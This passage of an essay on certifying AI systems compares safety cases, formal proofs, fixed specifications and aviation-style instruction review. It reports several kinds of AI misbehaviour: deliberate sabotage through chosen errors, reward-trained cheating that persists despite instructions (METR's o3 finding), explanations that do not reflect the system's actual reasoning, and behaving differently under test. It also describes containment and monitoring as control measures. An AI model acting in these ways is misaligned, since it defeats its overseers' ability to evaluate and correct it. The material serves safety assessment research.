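The company can also use numbers to argue that rare errors are tolerable. If the agent takes *N* actions and at most a fraction ε of them are wrong, up to ε*N* actions could do harm. The company has to show that ε*N* is less than *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1 percent, there could be ten bad actions, which is tolerable if serious sabotage takes 50 but not if it takes five. Buhl and colleagues sensibly assume that the agent would use its errors in the most damaging way possible.

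Buhl and colleagues make the objective easier to defend by excluding questions that involve value judgements and by defining honesty as giving correct answers. A company would want more than that from a researcher. A report could contain only true statements and still mislead its readers, and they concede that their final check might miss this.

They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. Still, the sketch gives an assessor a list of what has to be true for the reward to produce the intended behaviour, which a reward formula does not provide.

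Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also want AI systems to help people judge work that people can't check alone, so that training rewards the right behaviour. But they add a separate defence in case training fails, in which the company treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricts its access and monitors its actions. A safety case that relied on those restrictions could succeed even if the objective were wrong, as long as the restrictions held.

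Buhl and colleagues report that, by 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future AI systems that cross set capability levels, and OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to similar documents. Such a document could rely mainly on containment, so an assessor would need to check whether it contains any argument that the training objective is right.

### Proofs and the safety specification

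In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more mathematical kind of argument. It needs a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a limit on the chance that it won't. Such a guarantee could have the form

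P(the outcome violates *S*, given policy π and world model *W*) ≤ δ

where *S* is the specification and δ is the accepted risk. The formal analysis of ACAS X advice was a small example of the approach, with assumptions about how aircraft move as the world model and a safe separation as the specification.

The obvious objection is that the specification is the hard part. If *S* omits something important, a flawless proof can certify a dangerous system. The world model can also be wrong. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) lists assumptions behind one assurance method for ACAS Xu, including perfect sensors and cooperative intruders. If these assumptions are false, the assurance no longer holds, even if the neural network still reproduces every entry in its table.

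Supporters can reply that a safety specification only has to rule out serious harm, not include everything people want, and that it can be stricter than necessary. "Never stay within one metre of a fire door for more than ten seconds" is much easier to write than a complete account of what makes a good hospital porter. People can also read such a rule and argue about it before anyone trains the robot.

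This reply works well for harms that engineers can measure. It helps less with a rule such as "leave no patient worse off", which would need a definition of "worse off" and a world model that includes medicine. Even when a rule is simple, optimisation can lead a robot to follow it and still cause harm. A robot that earns points for deliveries may wait 1.1 metres from the fire door because that saves time, and still block a hospital bed. A stricter rule would prevent this, but if engineers keep adding margins, the robot may eventually be unable to make deliveries.

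Shah and colleagues also have a practical doubt, because they consider it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030 and are unsure whether methods with strong theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. They therefore favour methods that developers can add to current training. Faster proofs would ease this concern, but people would still have to decide what to prove about the system.

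### Can a fixed specification be enough?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification of human values is enough to keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so no set of weights on them is correct.
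- A capable system changes the world, and with it the meaning of the concepts in its specification.

For example, developers might train a system to be "transparent" when that only means explaining itself clearly. The system might later learn to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, and it would still meet the original specification. Spizzirri attributes this problem to what the paper calls closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs.

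The first two problems threaten certification less than they might seem to. Regulators set an acceptable accident rate through a process that people can challenge, rather than trying to derive it from observations of how people behave. The ACAS X committees likewise needed a trade-off between needless alerts and near collisions that pilots, airlines and regulators would accept, and it didn't have to be the only correct one. Such a compromise can still be unfair, especially to people not represented on the committee, but it gives engineers something definite to build and test.

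The problem of changing concepts is harder to answer. The natural response is to revise the specification regularly. Spizzirri replies that this only replaces one fixed snapshot with a newer one, but the age of the snapshot matters a lot. Suppose that *t* months after each revision, an outdated specification causes harm at a rate of *t* incidents per month. Yearly revision then results in 72 incidents a year, and quarterly revision results in 18. If the system changes its surroundings four times as fast, quarterly revision results in 72 as well. On this view, safety depends on whether people can revise the specification fast enough to keep up with those changes.

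Aviation's record on that point isn't encouraging, since the last update to TCAS took nearly six years. Aircraft and airspace change slowly enough for that pace to be workable, but a general AI system could change the work around it much faster.

Spizzirri's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through contact with people and with the consequences of its actions. Such a system would be very difficult to certify, because its values might be different a year after approval. Spizzirri admits that the values could drift or that someone could manipulate them, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. Spizzirri also does not claim to prove that every fixed approach fails, and accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside monitoring.

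### Treating instructions as certification documents

Zietsman is more optimistic about borrowing from aviation, but applies its methods to the written instructions that govern an AI system instead of to the system itself. These include a company's standing instructions to a chatbot and files that describe how coding agents should work on a project. Instructions determine a language model's behaviour less reliably than code determines that of conventional software, but they are fixed text that somebody can review before use.

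Zietsman wants such documents to connect each claim to evidence, define what evidence is good enough, and state when they need to be checked again. The model for the last requirement is DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, which requires applicants to show that a tool's earlier qualification still applies if its operating environment changes.

Zietsman had AI models score 34 real instruction files on seven principles. Thirty-two scored below half marks, and none stated when it would expire or need review. An earlier version of the test, with five principles, had failed only 37 percent of the files. The failure rate rose partly because every file scored zero on expiry, so each needed 3.5 of the other 6 points (58 percent) to pass, whereas the earlier test required 50 percent. Zietsman acknowledges a circularity in having designed the test that found the gap, and has no data showing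 that files with low scores lead to more failures.

The most useful finding is that expiry conditions are missing. If Boeing's original MCAS requirements had stated that their safety assessment applied only up to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, the change to 2.5 degrees would have triggered a review, though someone would still have had to do it well.

A well-structured document can still specify the wrong objective. Zietsman matches DO-178C's demand for accurate requirements with a principle that the document should define success. The landing-camera company could define success as marking the corners of the pavement, name a reviewer, specify the evidence and set an expiry date. It would get a good score, but its camera would guide pilots to the wrong place. Zietsman also treats a set of requirements as complete when everything traces up and down between documents, but tracing can't reveal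 a need that nobody wrote down.

Better instructions also leave the training objective unchanged, because developers give them to a model that has already been trained. If past rewards taught the model to cheat, it may keep cheating even when clearly told not to, as METR found with o3. Clear instructions do give testers a better standard for recognising the cheating.

### Certifying only bounded functions

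A more cautious position is that regulators should certify learned systems only for limited functions. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) limited their analysis in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which they called a reasonable first step, but they included functions at every level of criticality. The draft of ED-324 limits both the type of learning and the criticality of the functions.

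Limiting a function makes its objective easier to check. A landing camera has one output, and surveyors can measure the correct answer. Limiting what a component can physically do helps even if its objective is wrong. But a narrow function can still be unsafe. MCAS moved a single control surface, and its requirements contributed to the deaths of 346 people. Boeing had also relaxed the original limit on how far MCAS could move that surface, so an assessor has to examine both whether a limit is tight enough now and how it might change.

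Regulators already license pilots and air traffic controllers for work that nobody could specify completely, using examinations, supervised practice and repeated checks, so they are not limited to certifying bounded functions. Project Bluebird's use of controllers' training standards suggests that parts of this approach could work for AI. But examiners can infer a great deal from a few hours with a human candidate because people resemble one another in ways that examiners know well. They have less basis for such inferences about an AI system, particularly one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

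For now, the more ambitious proposals also depend on limits on how the system is used. Buhl and colleagues' case concerns an agent that can do days of research without help, but the case requires an offline data centre, regular resets and a ban on questions about values. If the company later connected the agent to the internet or asked it to set research priorities, it would need a new argument, even if the agent and its training objective had not changed.
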